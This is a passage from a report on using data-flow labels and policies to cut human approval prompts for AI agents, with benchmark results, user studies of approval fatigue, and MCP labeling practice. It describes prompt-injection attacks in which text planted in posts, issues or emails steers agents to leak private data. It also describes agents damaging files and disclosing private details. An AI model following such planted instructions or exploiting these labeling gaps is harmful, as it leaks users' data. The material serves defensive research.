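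Adding labels to a basic loop removed between a fifth and a third of the approvals and left the completion rate unchanged. This is the clearest evidence that data-flow rules can replace some approvals, because the two versions differ only in when approval is required. With o3-mini, hiding text from the planner raised the reduction to 61%, and PRUDENTIA's planning raised it to 66%.

The benefit of the more elaborate designs varied with the model. With o4-mini, FIDES needed slightly more approvals than the basic loop with labels, partly because it completed more tasks. PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA needed more approvals than FIDES and completed fewer tasks without any approvals. The planner has to understand the policies well enough to work around them, and GPT-4o is the only one of the four models that is not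 a reasoning model. GPT-5, the most capable of the four, gained the most. Current models are stronger, so these figures may understate what PRUDENTIA could do today.

However, AgentDojo's tasks are short, and most need few approvals under any rule. With o3-mini, the basic loop needed about 0.8 approvals per completed task and PRUDENTIA needed 0.24. If the user is willing to give one approval per task, the basic loop completes 54.4% of the tasks and PRUDENTIA 66.1%, so the gap shrinks from 35 percentage points to 12. A company that labels more of its data as untrusted than the benchmark does would also see a smaller reduction in approvals.

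With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA's planning made it cost about four to ten times as much per task as the basic loop with labels, though the average stayed below seven cents. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce the cost.

### Zero approvals on WASP

The same researchers tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. The agent has to comment on a post or upvote it on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, where an attacker has planted instructions in posts and issues. The benchmark has 84 combinations of task and attack.

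Across four models, the basic agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.65 approvals, and attacks diverted it from its task in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases. PRUDENTIA needed no approvals, and no attack diverted it. With every model, it completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent.

These tasks suit the method unusually well because they are data-independent, meaning that an agent can, for example, upvote a post without reading it. The researchers labeled the text of posts as untrusted and the website's own buttons and fields as trusted, so every click comes from a trusted context. They also counted each click and keystroke as a consequential action, so the basic agent has to request many approvals. If the user instead asked the agent to upvote only the posts that report a real bug, the number of approvals under the method would probably no longer be zero.

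### How often people refuse dangerous actions

For all these counts, Kolluri and colleagues assume that a user approves every call needed for a legitimate task and stops every call that results from an attack. Under that assumption, the basic loop that asks about everything is as secure as PRUDENTIA and differs only in the number of requests. If people approve dangerous calls, both are less secure than they appear. PRUDENTIA and FIDES still have an advantage, because they hide planted text from the planner, so fewer dangerous calls reach the user.

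The largest controlled study suggests that people often approve dangerous calls. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks with Claude Code. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

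The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with a real project. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have worked faster or less carefully from the start, which could explain part of the decline. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing human approval with its own product, auto mode, in which a model checks each action and blocks the risky ones. Even with these caveats, 13.6% is far below the 100% refusal rate assumed in the benchmark.

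Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). People refused only six of the 116 it missed, so having a person review everything auto mode allowed would have added little protection in this study while requiring many approval requests. Auto mode relies on a model's judgment, but Anthropic has added one check that resembles permitted flow. Before the agent uploads code to a repository, the software looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

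Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The company takes the difference as a sign that people approve individual actions by reflex. But a user may reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job, which is little evidence of whether they would notice an attack. A high approval rate may also be correct if nearly all the requests are harmless. In a sample of OpenAI's internal work, a model that reviewed requests by the company's coding agent, Codex, to act outside its sandbox approved 99.1% of them.

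Users' choice of settings is better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. About half had written rules that allow some shell commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. According to *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and grant more autonomy as they gain experience. Some of these choices may reflect justified trust, but they still remove the person from the decision.

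### Which dangers people miss

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from an online game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Across more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about one threat in three.

Players missed threats more often when the danger was less visible. They approved 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk, 33.4% of those that sent data out or ran unknown code, and 35.0% of those that read material outside the task, such as stored passwords. The most frequently missed threat was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. The name suggests a routine check, but the command runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. In the game, the script sent data to an outside server. The full script appeared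 in the agent's history just above the request, but most players either did not read it or did not see the problem.

Players also refused many harmless commands. For example, they blocked 45% of requests to delete old build files. About 35% of players caught every threat, but some did so by refusing commands indiscriminately. Only 21% caught every threat while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

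About 34% of the commands were threats, whereas a working developer might see none for weeks. The players had chosen to play a security game, many of them probably after seeing it on a programmers' forum, and they knew they were being tested. These conditions should make them more alert than usual, although the time limit and the lack of real consequences should make them less so. The overall miss rate is therefore a poor guide to everyday use. The differences between commands are more reliable because the same conditions applied to all of them. Those differences matter for data-flow rules because people were worst at spotting unauthorized access and leaks, which often depend on facts that the command does not show.

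The same weakness appears in reports of real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. They include 158 cases of confirmed harm, as well as demonstrated attacks and weaknesses. User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the request gave too little information to judge (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

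The collection cannot show how often review works, because people rarely file a report when they refuse a bad command. But in most of the cases involving user review, nobody looked at a request. Better wording would not have helped those users unless there had also been fewer requests.

### Whether fewer requests bring better decisions

Advocates of data-flow rules hope that people who see fewer requests will read each one more carefully. The decline in Anthropic's study is consistent with this, but it does not show that a person would do better with fewer requests from the start.

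Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested the idea more directly with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to decide whether to approve each action. For another group, a model approved eight routine actions and left the other ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the request.

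Removing nearly half of the requests did not visibly improve how well people judged the rest. People who saw fewer requests approved 46.1% of the excessive actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw everything. However, the session took about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to set in. Some of the approvals may also have been sensible. Most people in both groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many travelers would welcome.

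A third group wrote their own rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. They received 10.9 requests on average and approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, 60% of the excessive actions went ahead. Selection could explain part of the high approval rate, because people who chose "never" for a category received no requests about it. The group still blocked fewer excessive actions than the group that judged every action, and the time saved was too small to be reliable once Yan included the time spent writing rules.

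None of the seven actions came from an attacker. A data-flow policy that accepts any action from a trusted context would have allowed them all without asking for approval, so the experiment tests people's attention, not the value of labels.

An attacker can also control the number of requests. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and models an attack that floods the reviewer with requests. The result comes from a model of fatigue, not from measurements of real people. Label creep could make such flooding easy, because a single untrusted email could lead to dozens of harmless requests before a dangerous one. Hiding the email from the planner reduces this risk.

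Timing affects the burden too. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied when an agent should pause so that the user can catch its mistakes. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the first error occurs at step m is

pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p).

If each step has a 90% chance of being correct, a ten-step task has only a 35% chance of finishing without an error. Checking after every step catches errors early but takes a lot of time. If users check only at the end, they have to search the whole history for a mistake and redo everything after it. The researchers' software works backward from the last step to choose when to pause for a check so that the user's expected time is as short as possible.

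They tried this schedule with 48 people, who repaired errors in simulated shopping, image editing and cooking-game tasks. Compared with a single check at the end, pausing during the task reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 people preferred it. Pausing reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early, but the extra checks increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. The researchers planted errors in nearly every trial, and they measured time and preference, not whether people can detect an attack. As agents make fewer mistakes, the same calculation would produce fewer pauses.

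This schedule places checks where they save the most work. Those points may not fall just before the calls that a data-flow policy selects, which are the ones that could leak data or carry out an outsider's instructions.

### What a flow-aware request can show

Labels can make approval requests more informative as well as less frequent. When Alex's assistant drafts the reply to Marco, an ordinary request would show the message. A request based on labels could also show that the assistant read Priya's email about the quarterly figures before writing the reply, and that Marco isn't allowed to read that email. If the problem is an untrusted source, the request could name the sender whose text the agent read before proposing the action.

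Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing labels and the data's origin in this way but leave the design for future work. They point out that attackers cannot change the labels or prevent a request from appearing, but might be able to manipulate what the person sees. The explanation should therefore come from the software's records rather than the agent, because a planted instruction could make the agent describe a leak as a routine update.

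Careful design cannot prevent needless warnings, such as one about Marco's email when the assistant is only thanking Priya. If most warnings are like this, Alex will probably learn to ignore them.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested a request of this kind with users in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their example, an agent may send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes it copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, but the file contains the raw rows copied in the earlier step.

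The software records every tool call and tracks which files the agent built from which data. It uses these records to state in the approval request that the attachment contains material built from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. The request also quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, and links the statement to the recorded events. The person still has to decide whether the action breaks the restriction.

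The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the request. Each person judged 12 actions, half of them violations:

| What the request showed | Violations approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool call | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
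| The exact call, the restriction and a full log in order of time | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

More information went with fewer bad approvals. The last two rows contain the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of connecting those facts for the reader. After adjustment, the difference was 7.9 percentage points in favor of the connected version, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the study was too small to establish that the connected version helps more than a complete log. It gave no advantage for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved seven of 30 with either version.

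People also spent about twice as long on the most detailed requests as on those with the short description, which is acceptable for a few requests a day but not for hundreds. Data-flow rules that remove most requests would make the extra time more manageable.

In an office where only 1% of requests were violations, people with the same error rates would correctly refuse about eight of every 1,000 requests and wrongly refuse about 140. In practice they would probably become more trusting, refusing fewer legitimate actions but missing more violations. Nobody has yet tested a flow-aware request when violations are this rare. This study also mainly tested showing people where data came from, rather than listing who would gain access to it, as Microsoft's sample policy for Teams does.

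A request of this kind also depends on accurate tracking. In a separate test on 120 violations, Hossain and colleagues' software detected 89.2%. Without its record of which files came from which data, its detection rate for violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 86.2% to 60.0%. When the software blocked actions automatically, unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one small model, and completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. This improvement was much larger than any from rewording the request, and it needed no human judgment. These results suggest blocking the clear violations and asking people only about the cases the software cannot settle.

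### Choices beyond yes and no

The choices offered in an approval request also affect what happens later. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115 more. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. They also recommend making clear whether the user can undo an action.

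The researchers found that refusing one action is different from ruling out a whole approach. If Alex refuses to let the assistant email a file to a supplier, the assistant might try to share a link instead. A useful request would let Alex say whether the problem is the email or the supplier receiving the file at all. If Alex doesn't want the supplier to have the file, the software could use labels to block every route by which the supplier could read it. The researchers based these recommendations on practitioners' reports of their own decisions and did not test whether the recommendations reduce mistakes.

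People can also approve file changes after seeing the result. Zhong, Liao and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts or discards them. The agent can inspect what each command did and undo it. At the end, the user reviews the files that the agent added, changed or deleted, which is easier than predicting the effects of a command. On 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the temporary area, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, but needed fewer interactions with the user when using it.

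It is unclear whether people would notice the damage in the other three tasks, since reviewing a long list of changes can be as tiring as answering a series of requests. The method cannot undo a disclosure, so YoloFS still requires approval before an agent reads sensitive files, such as the keys that give access to other computers. Holding back an email or a payment would also delay it, just as an approval request does.

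## Who assigns the labels and writes the policies

Warning Alex about Marco in an approval request is useful only if the software has correct information about who may read Priya's email. The formal guarantees depend on the same information, because the proofs assume that the first label on each email, file or web page is right. Narisetty and colleagues found the assignment of these first labels "under-specified in every system" they surveyed, and they expect real deployments to fail at this step.

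People tend to notice a label that is too strict, because the needless approval requests annoy them. A label that is too permissive triggers no requests, so people may not discover it until after a leak.

### Sources of the first labels

Software can take labels from several sources, most of which companies set up for other purposes:

| Source | What it indicates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
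| Access list on a file | Who may open the file | Someone shared a folder of salary records with the whole company by accident |
| Authenticated sender | Whose account sent a message | The sender forwarded a stranger's text, or a thief is using the account |
| Repository visibility | Whether outsiders can read or propose code | A collaborator copied outside code into a private repository |
| Tool developer | What the tool reads and changes | The developer doesn't know which of a company's records are secret |
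| Administrator | The company's own rules | An update changes what the tool does, and the administrator doesn't notice |
| User | The purpose of the task | The user pastes in text that someone else wrote |

Most designs trust whatever the user enters. Narisetty and colleagues repeat Willison's warning that this fails if an attacker tricks the user into pasting untrusted text. For example, if Alex pastes a supplier's message into the chat and asks for a summary, any instruction hidden in the message gets the same label as Alex's own request. An interface could trust only typed text, but then it would treat Alex's own pasted notes as untrusted.

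A similar problem arises if a colleague, Priya, writes a market report that quotes a competitor's web page, and the quoted passage contains a planted instruction. The software labels the whole file as trusted because Priya's account saved it, so the trusted action policy lets the agent act on the instruction. To label the passage correctly, the software would have to track it from Priya's browser into the report, so the browser and the word processor would have to carry labels too.

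Tool descriptions can also be wrong without anyone intending harm. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) attributes some mismatches between a tool's description and its code to outdated documentation or incomplete disclosure.

### Labels in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a server offers tools and a client runs the agent. Microsoft attaches labels to tool calls and results using `_meta`, a general-purpose metadata field in MCP messages. A label can cover a whole message or one part of it, such as the text of a Teams post. Servers can publish a policy for each tool in the same field, as in the sample policy for Teams. Clients that don't recognize the labels ignore them, so servers can add labels without breaking those clients. However, the labels protect only users whose client checks them.

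Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to GitHub's MCP server. In Microsoft's summary, content from public repositories is public and untrusted, and content from private repositories is private and trusted. The documentation for the labeling code, pkg.go.dev's *ifc*, is more detailed:

| Data | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Trusted only in private repositories | Same as the repository |
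| Issues | Untrusted | Same as the repository |
| Logs of automated jobs | Untrusted, because they repeat text from outside sources | Same as the repository |
| List of collaborators | Trusted, because GitHub maintains it | Private, even for a public repository |
| Releases | Trusted, because only collaborators publish them | Private if the repository is private or any release is a draft |
| Security alerts | Untrusted, because they quote code that an attacker may have written | Private |

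These rules reflect details that an outside administrator could easily miss, such as the restricted list of collaborators on a public project. But they still base trust on who was allowed to add the text, so if a collaborator's release notes quote an outsider's description of a bug, the quotation counts as trusted.

Even developers who know the service well can get such rules wrong. In May 2026, a GitHub developer proposed labeling search results from several repositories public if any of those repositories was public (gokhanarkan, 2026, *Add ifc label for search_issues tool*). If a search had found one public issue and ten private ones, the results would have been labeled public, and permitted flow would have let an agent post all eleven anywhere. The tests passed because the developer had written them to expect this label. An automated reviewer raised three other problems but missed this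 one. A human reviewer caught it, and the developer reversed the rule.

An early version of the label for repository searches had a related error. It marked all results as public because the person searching could already see them, even though other people might not have access. The developer corrected this too.

The labels are not yet part of the MCP standard. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the project's blog, recommends `_meta` for trying out ideas but notes that off-the-shelf clients won't read a key they don't know. Engineers at GitHub and OpenAI have proposed standard trust and sensitivity annotations. A summary in the discussion of *SEP-1862*, a related Model Context Protocol proposal, describes markers that persist throughout a session and separate markers for each item in mixed search results.

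The proposal was still a draft in April 2026, according to the charter of the Model Context Protocol group that discusses annotations. The group was still asking whether tool results should carry annotations at all. In late November, the protocol's index listed no accepted or final proposal on trust or sensitivity labels. For now, labels work only between servers and clients whose developers have agreed on a format.

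### The labeling gateway and Agent Framework

For servers that provide no labels, Microsoft has released an open-source gateway that sits between the client and the server and adds them. Someone has to supply three things for each tool:

1. An output schema, which describes the structure of the tool's results so that labels can attach to individual fields.
2. A Python function that works out the labels of the results from the labels of the arguments.
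3. A policy in Rego, a language for writing access rules, or a choice of one of the built-in policies.

The gateway comes with support for selected tools in Microsoft's Work IQ servers, which connect agents to services such as mail and Teams. Supporting other servers can take a lot of work. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers from the official registry. Of these, 195 ran, with a median of eight tools each and a maximum of 300. A company that connected ten servers with eight tools each would need a labeling function, a schema and a policy for each of the 80 tools, and would have to check them again whenever a tool changed.

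Developers who use Microsoft's Agent Framework can instead set labels in each tool's code. In a tool that reads GitHub issues, a few lines mark the text as untrusted and set its confidentiality based on the repository's visibility. Developers can also turn off enforcement at first and check the log to see which calls the policies would have blocked.

The framework in Microsoft's documentation, however, has only three confidentiality levels: public, private and user identity, which covers personal data and passwords. It doesn't list individual readers. Priya's email and Marco's would both be private, so the software would have to stop both the leak to Marco and a harmless reply, or allow both.

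As of June 2026, Agent Framework's labels were experimental and available only in Python. Copilot CLI tracked labels only if users turned on a special setting.

### Inferring labels from tool annotations

A cheaper approach uses information that some servers already provide. MCP lets developers annotate a tool with four yes-or-no hints about its behavior:

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Value to assume if missing |
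|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may be destructive, not just additions | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True |

Microsoft suggests deriving policies from these hints so that nobody has to write a function or policy for each tool. The software would always allow a read-only tool that stays within a closed system. If a read-only tool reaches outside, the software would allow it only when all the arguments were public. It would ask the user about destructive tools. It could also label results from outside-facing tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private.

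The inferred labels are coarse, and one wrong hint can remove a protection. A developer might describe a mail search as closed because the mailbox belongs to the company, and the software would then label strangers' emails as trusted. If a tool that sends data to an outside server had the hints "read-only" and "closed", the software would run it with any data.

The Model Context Protocol post warns that a dishonest server can also mark a tool as read-only and then delete files. Clients are therefore supposed to distrust annotations unless they trust the server. In practice, most clients trust any server the user chooses to install.

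Many tools have no hints to use. Afsar found that 58.8% of the 2,766 tools in the random sample had no annotations, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set that included well-known servers. Developers had annotated either every tool on a server or none, so a company can quickly identify the servers that need annotations. The sample covered only servers that run on the user's own computer and come from one software repository, so the share of tools without annotations may differ for hosted services.

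Missing annotations are safe if applications treat unannotated tools as destructive, but this leads to many more approval requests. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired 269 destructive tools with 25 open-source agent applications. By default, 60.7% of the pairs let the tool run without human approval. If the applications asked for approval for every tool not annotated as read-only or non-destructive, this share would fall to 5.4%. In the remaining pairs, the destructive tool is wrongly annotated as safe.

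Under the stricter rule, users would also get more requests for tools that the researchers' filter had flagged as possibly destructive but that turned out not to be. The share of these pairs with a request would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The filter also missed many destructive tools. Including them would raise the unapproved share under the stricter rule from 5.4% to at least 10.6% across a wider group of 41 applications and developer toolkits.

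In 39 of the 41 clients, marking a tool as destructive did not affect whether the user was asked for approval. Yao and colleagues also found that server and client developers often leave the decision to each other. One server skips its own confirmation by default because its developer expects clients to ask, but 32 of the 41 clients have no approval step by default. A company that relies on annotations therefore has to check that its client acts on them.

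### Defaults for unlabeled data

When a label is missing, the software has to assume one. The choice matters most for tools that a developer forgot about:

| Default label | Forgotten tool returns a stranger's text | Forgotten tool returns private data |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | The text can steer the agent | The data can leak |
| Untrusted and public | Trusted action fails | The data can leak |
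| Untrusted and readable only by the user | Trusted action fails | Permitted flow fails for any other reader |

In its launch post of May 20, 2026, Microsoft wrote that Agent Framework treated unlabeled tools as trusted and public, the least safe of these defaults. It asked developers whether the default should be stricter. Microsoft's documentation now gives the default as untrusted and public, so a skill file that an agent loads through an unlabeled tool counts as untrusted.

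Under the newer default, an omitted label leads to a restriction only for integrity, although Microsoft describes the default as failing closed. If a developer forgets to label a payroll tool, the software treats salaries as public. If a designer accepts either trusted action or permitted flow as sufficient, the integrity protection also disappears, because public data always passes permitted flow.

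The documentation also describes a fallback in which a tool's result inherits the combined label of its inputs. This works for a tool that summarizes text it receives, but not for one that fetches a file, because the file's name may be trusted and public while its contents are untrusted and private.

When a server is unsure how to label data, omitting the label is safe only if the client then assumes the strictest one. A draft of GitHub's label for file contents could mark a private file as public and untrusted if the software failed to look up the repository's visibility. gokhanarkan (2026), in *Add ifc label for get_file_contents tool*, changed the code to omit the label in that case and described labels as "best-effort metadata, not security gating yet". But a client that assumes unlabeled data is trusted and public would give the file an even less restrictive label than the draft did.

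Under the strictest default, one unlabeled result would make the agent request approval for nearly every later message to someone else. These requests would show developers which labels were missing, but they might also lead users to turn the checks off.

### Labeling whole tools in SAMOS

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis by Ntousakis (2026), presents SAMOS, a system that requires less work because it labels tools instead of data. A developer or administrator labels what each tool reads and what it writes as high or low confidentiality. Up to five optional annotations describe what else the tool needs, such as network access or particular files. The company with 80 tools would need 160 labels and no labeling functions.

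In SAMOS, a gateway keeps a confidentiality level for the session and checks each call against it. Ntousakis applied SAMOS to the attack in which a public GitHub issue contains instructions for an agent to publish private data. Once the agent reads the issue, the session has a low level, so the gateway blocks the agent's attempt to open a private repository.

This stops the attack earlier than permitted flow would, but it also stops useful work. A programmer's agent could not compare a public bug report with private code, even if it sent nothing out. Permitted flow would allow the comparison and block only the publication of private data.

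Labeling whole tools also fails when one tool reads both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests either having the tool report the level of each result, which brings back data labels, or splitting the tool in two. The thesis contains this one case study and no measurements of labeling time, errors or completed tasks. Ntousakis acknowledges that manual labels may be inconsistent between deployments and hopes to infer them automatically.

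### Deriving rules from possible harms

Deciding what a tool should be allowed to do requires more than knowing what it does. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) derives rules for tool use from System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method engineers use to find hazards in aircraft and other complex systems. In its example, a user has an agent that resolves calendar conflicts, and schedules treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. Without any attacker involved, the agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to the user's colleagues.

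The analysis goes through these steps:

1. List everyone the agent affects, including the other people at a meeting.
2. Write down what each person values, such as privacy or prompt notice of changes.
3. Turn each value into a possible loss, such as the disclosure of private information.
4. Find actions by the agent that could cause the loss.
5. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write requirements.
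6. Translate the requirements into rules that software can check.

One rule for the calendar agent allows only an event's attendees to see its details. The software can take the permitted readers from the attendee list, so nobody has to label the appointment as medical. Another rule requires the agent to email every attendee after changing an event. No confidentiality or integrity label could express this rule, because it concerns an action the agent must take.

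The developer then decides which actions to block, require, allow or send to the user for confirmation. Doshi and colleagues want MCP servers to label each tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and the trustworthiness of its results. A label could also be "unsure", which would lead to a request instead of a guess.

The researchers tested the rules on a simplified model of the system in Alloy, a tool that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length for violations. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found a way for private data to leak in an email. With them, it found no violation, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. This result supports the logic of the rules, but it doesn't show that the labels in a real system would be accurate. The researchers had not yet built software to enforce the rules or measured how long the analysis takes.

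People who understand the agent's job have to do the analysis and repeat it for each kind of agent. Doshi and colleagues recommend it for agents with narrow tasks because precise requirements are hard to write for general-purpose agents. An assistant like Alex's, which handles email, files and chat, is much harder to analyze than one that only moves meetings.

### The experience of information-flow languages

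Programmers have had tools for checking data flow for decades but have not used them widely. Jif, an extension of Java from the late 1990s, lets programmers include labels in data types. Its compiler rejects a program that could send data somewhere the data's label forbids. The compiler can work out many labels inside a function, but programmers still have to think about labels wherever parts of a program exchange data. They also have to describe the flows in ordinary Java libraries, which have no labels. Jif has remained mainly a research language.

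Ntousakis describes detailed data labeling as a known difficulty. Doshi and colleagues similarly argue that labels for agents either take a lot of work to write by hand or depend on unreliable inference. Strict checking is probably another obstacle, because it also rejects harmless programs, and programmers then have to add exceptions.

Agents need fewer labels than Jif programs, because developers can label data where it enters through a tool instead of throughout the code. The developers of a large service can also label its data once for all users. GitHub's developers wrote one rule for collaborator lists, and it applies to every repository. Companies that rely on their own databases and little-known servers benefit less, because they have to write and maintain those labels themselves.

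## Actions that need approval whatever the data flow

If Alex asks the assistant to delete last year's drafts and it deletes a folder of signed contracts instead, both data-flow policies allow the deletion, because the assistant has read only trusted data and sends nothing to anyone. They also allow the assistant to pay a supplier $1,500 when Alex asked it to pay $150.

Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that data-flow rules replace human approval only for security. PRUDENTIA required no approvals on WASP because no call broke the policy, but the user may not have wanted every call.

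### Effects that are hard to undo

To catch wrong deletions and payments, a system has to request approval based on the action's effect. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a Google system that derives rules for an agent from the user's request, but explain why these rules are not enough. If the user names the wrong file, deleting it still matches the request. Whether a large transfer needs confirmation depends on how reversible it is and how much risk the user accepts, which the request alone does not show. They suggest adding a separate confirmation policy after the system's own checks.

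Many products already ask for approval by type of action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a finer scale, which rates each call and its arguments by what recovery would take:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify the user |
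| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable state | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act without authorization |

A call belongs in R1 only if the software has a full record of the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the agent can delete the message later, because people may already have read it.

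Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. Of the 203 tools that change something, they put 115 (57%) in R4. These ratings are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the originals, while 67 were stricter. Some differences came from assumptions about who might observe a change and who could reverse it, so a company would need to settle these questions before using the scale.

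Waghmare and Sufi also replayed recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to count the approval requests that different rules would have produced. In 1,209 runs without attacks, requiring approval for every write would have produced 1,895 requests, and requiring it only for high-severity actions would have produced 1,087. Their own rule, which also covers sending data to unapproved destinations after the agent has read something, would have produced 1,904.

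The high-severity rule would have caught only 9 of the 29 attack actions that the researchers could identify, while their own rule would have caught all 29. A company that uses labels to stop attacks can more safely keep its rule about effects narrow, because that rule only has to catch mistakes.

### False content that passes the policy

An agent can also send the right kind of message to the right person with the wrong content. For example, Costa and colleagues describe a planted instruction that causes the quarantined model to write an empty summary. Requiring the text to be trusted would catch this, but Alex would then have to approve every summary of outside mail.

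Labels and rules about the order of tool calls cannot distinguish a faithful summary from a distorted one. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), such monitoring cannot check judgments about the meaning of free text. Sapien uses a language model to compare the summary with its source and give a yes-or-no answer on whether it is faithful. Because the source may contain text written to mislead this model, Tiffany and colleagues let its answer block a call but never permit one that the other rules forbid.

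Approving a summary gives little protection, because Alex cannot tell from it that an email was left out or a deadline changed. Checking it against every source would take as long as reading the mail. It makes more sense for the assistant to ask for approval when someone is about to act on the content. If an email gives a new bank account for a supplier, the assistant can include it in the summary and name the sender. The first payment to that account should then wait for approval, and the request should show the original passage.

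### Permitted readers and inappropriate disclosures

Some disclosures are wrong even when the recipient is allowed to read the data. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that protecting privacy means sharing information in ways that suit the context in which people gave it and follow that context's norms. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) explains that the theory describes a flow of information by five parameters, all of which must fit the context's norms: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the sender may pass it on.

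Suppose Priya emails Alex and Nadia, the head of personnel, to say she needs six weeks off for surgery. Months later, Alex asks the assistant to write to Nadia recommending Priya for promotion. The assistant searches for emails about Priya and mentions the surgery to explain a gap in her results.

| Parameter | Arranging leave | Recommending a promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Person concerned | Priya | Priya |
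| Sender | Alex | Alex |
| Recipient | Nadia | Nadia |
| Type of information | Health | Health |
| Transmission principle | Priya shared it so that the company could arrange her leave | Priya did not agree to its use in judging her work |

The email's permitted readers are {Alex, Priya, Nadia}. Since {Nadia} ⊆ {Alex, Priya, Nadia}, permitted flow passes in both cases. A reader set records who may receive data but not the purpose or the relationship that makes sharing it appropriate. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a postal address is appropriate to share when arranging a delivery but not when requesting product support.

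Designers could add permitted purposes to the labels on data. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) describes earlier databases that tagged data this way and checked each query against the tags. It also describes systems that base access on the relationship between the requester and the person concerned. When an agent combines data, it could keep only the purposes that all the sources share, as it does with readers. If the purposes were {leave} for Priya's email and {pay, promotion} for her results, a letter drawing on both would have no permitted purpose, and the software would ask Alex.

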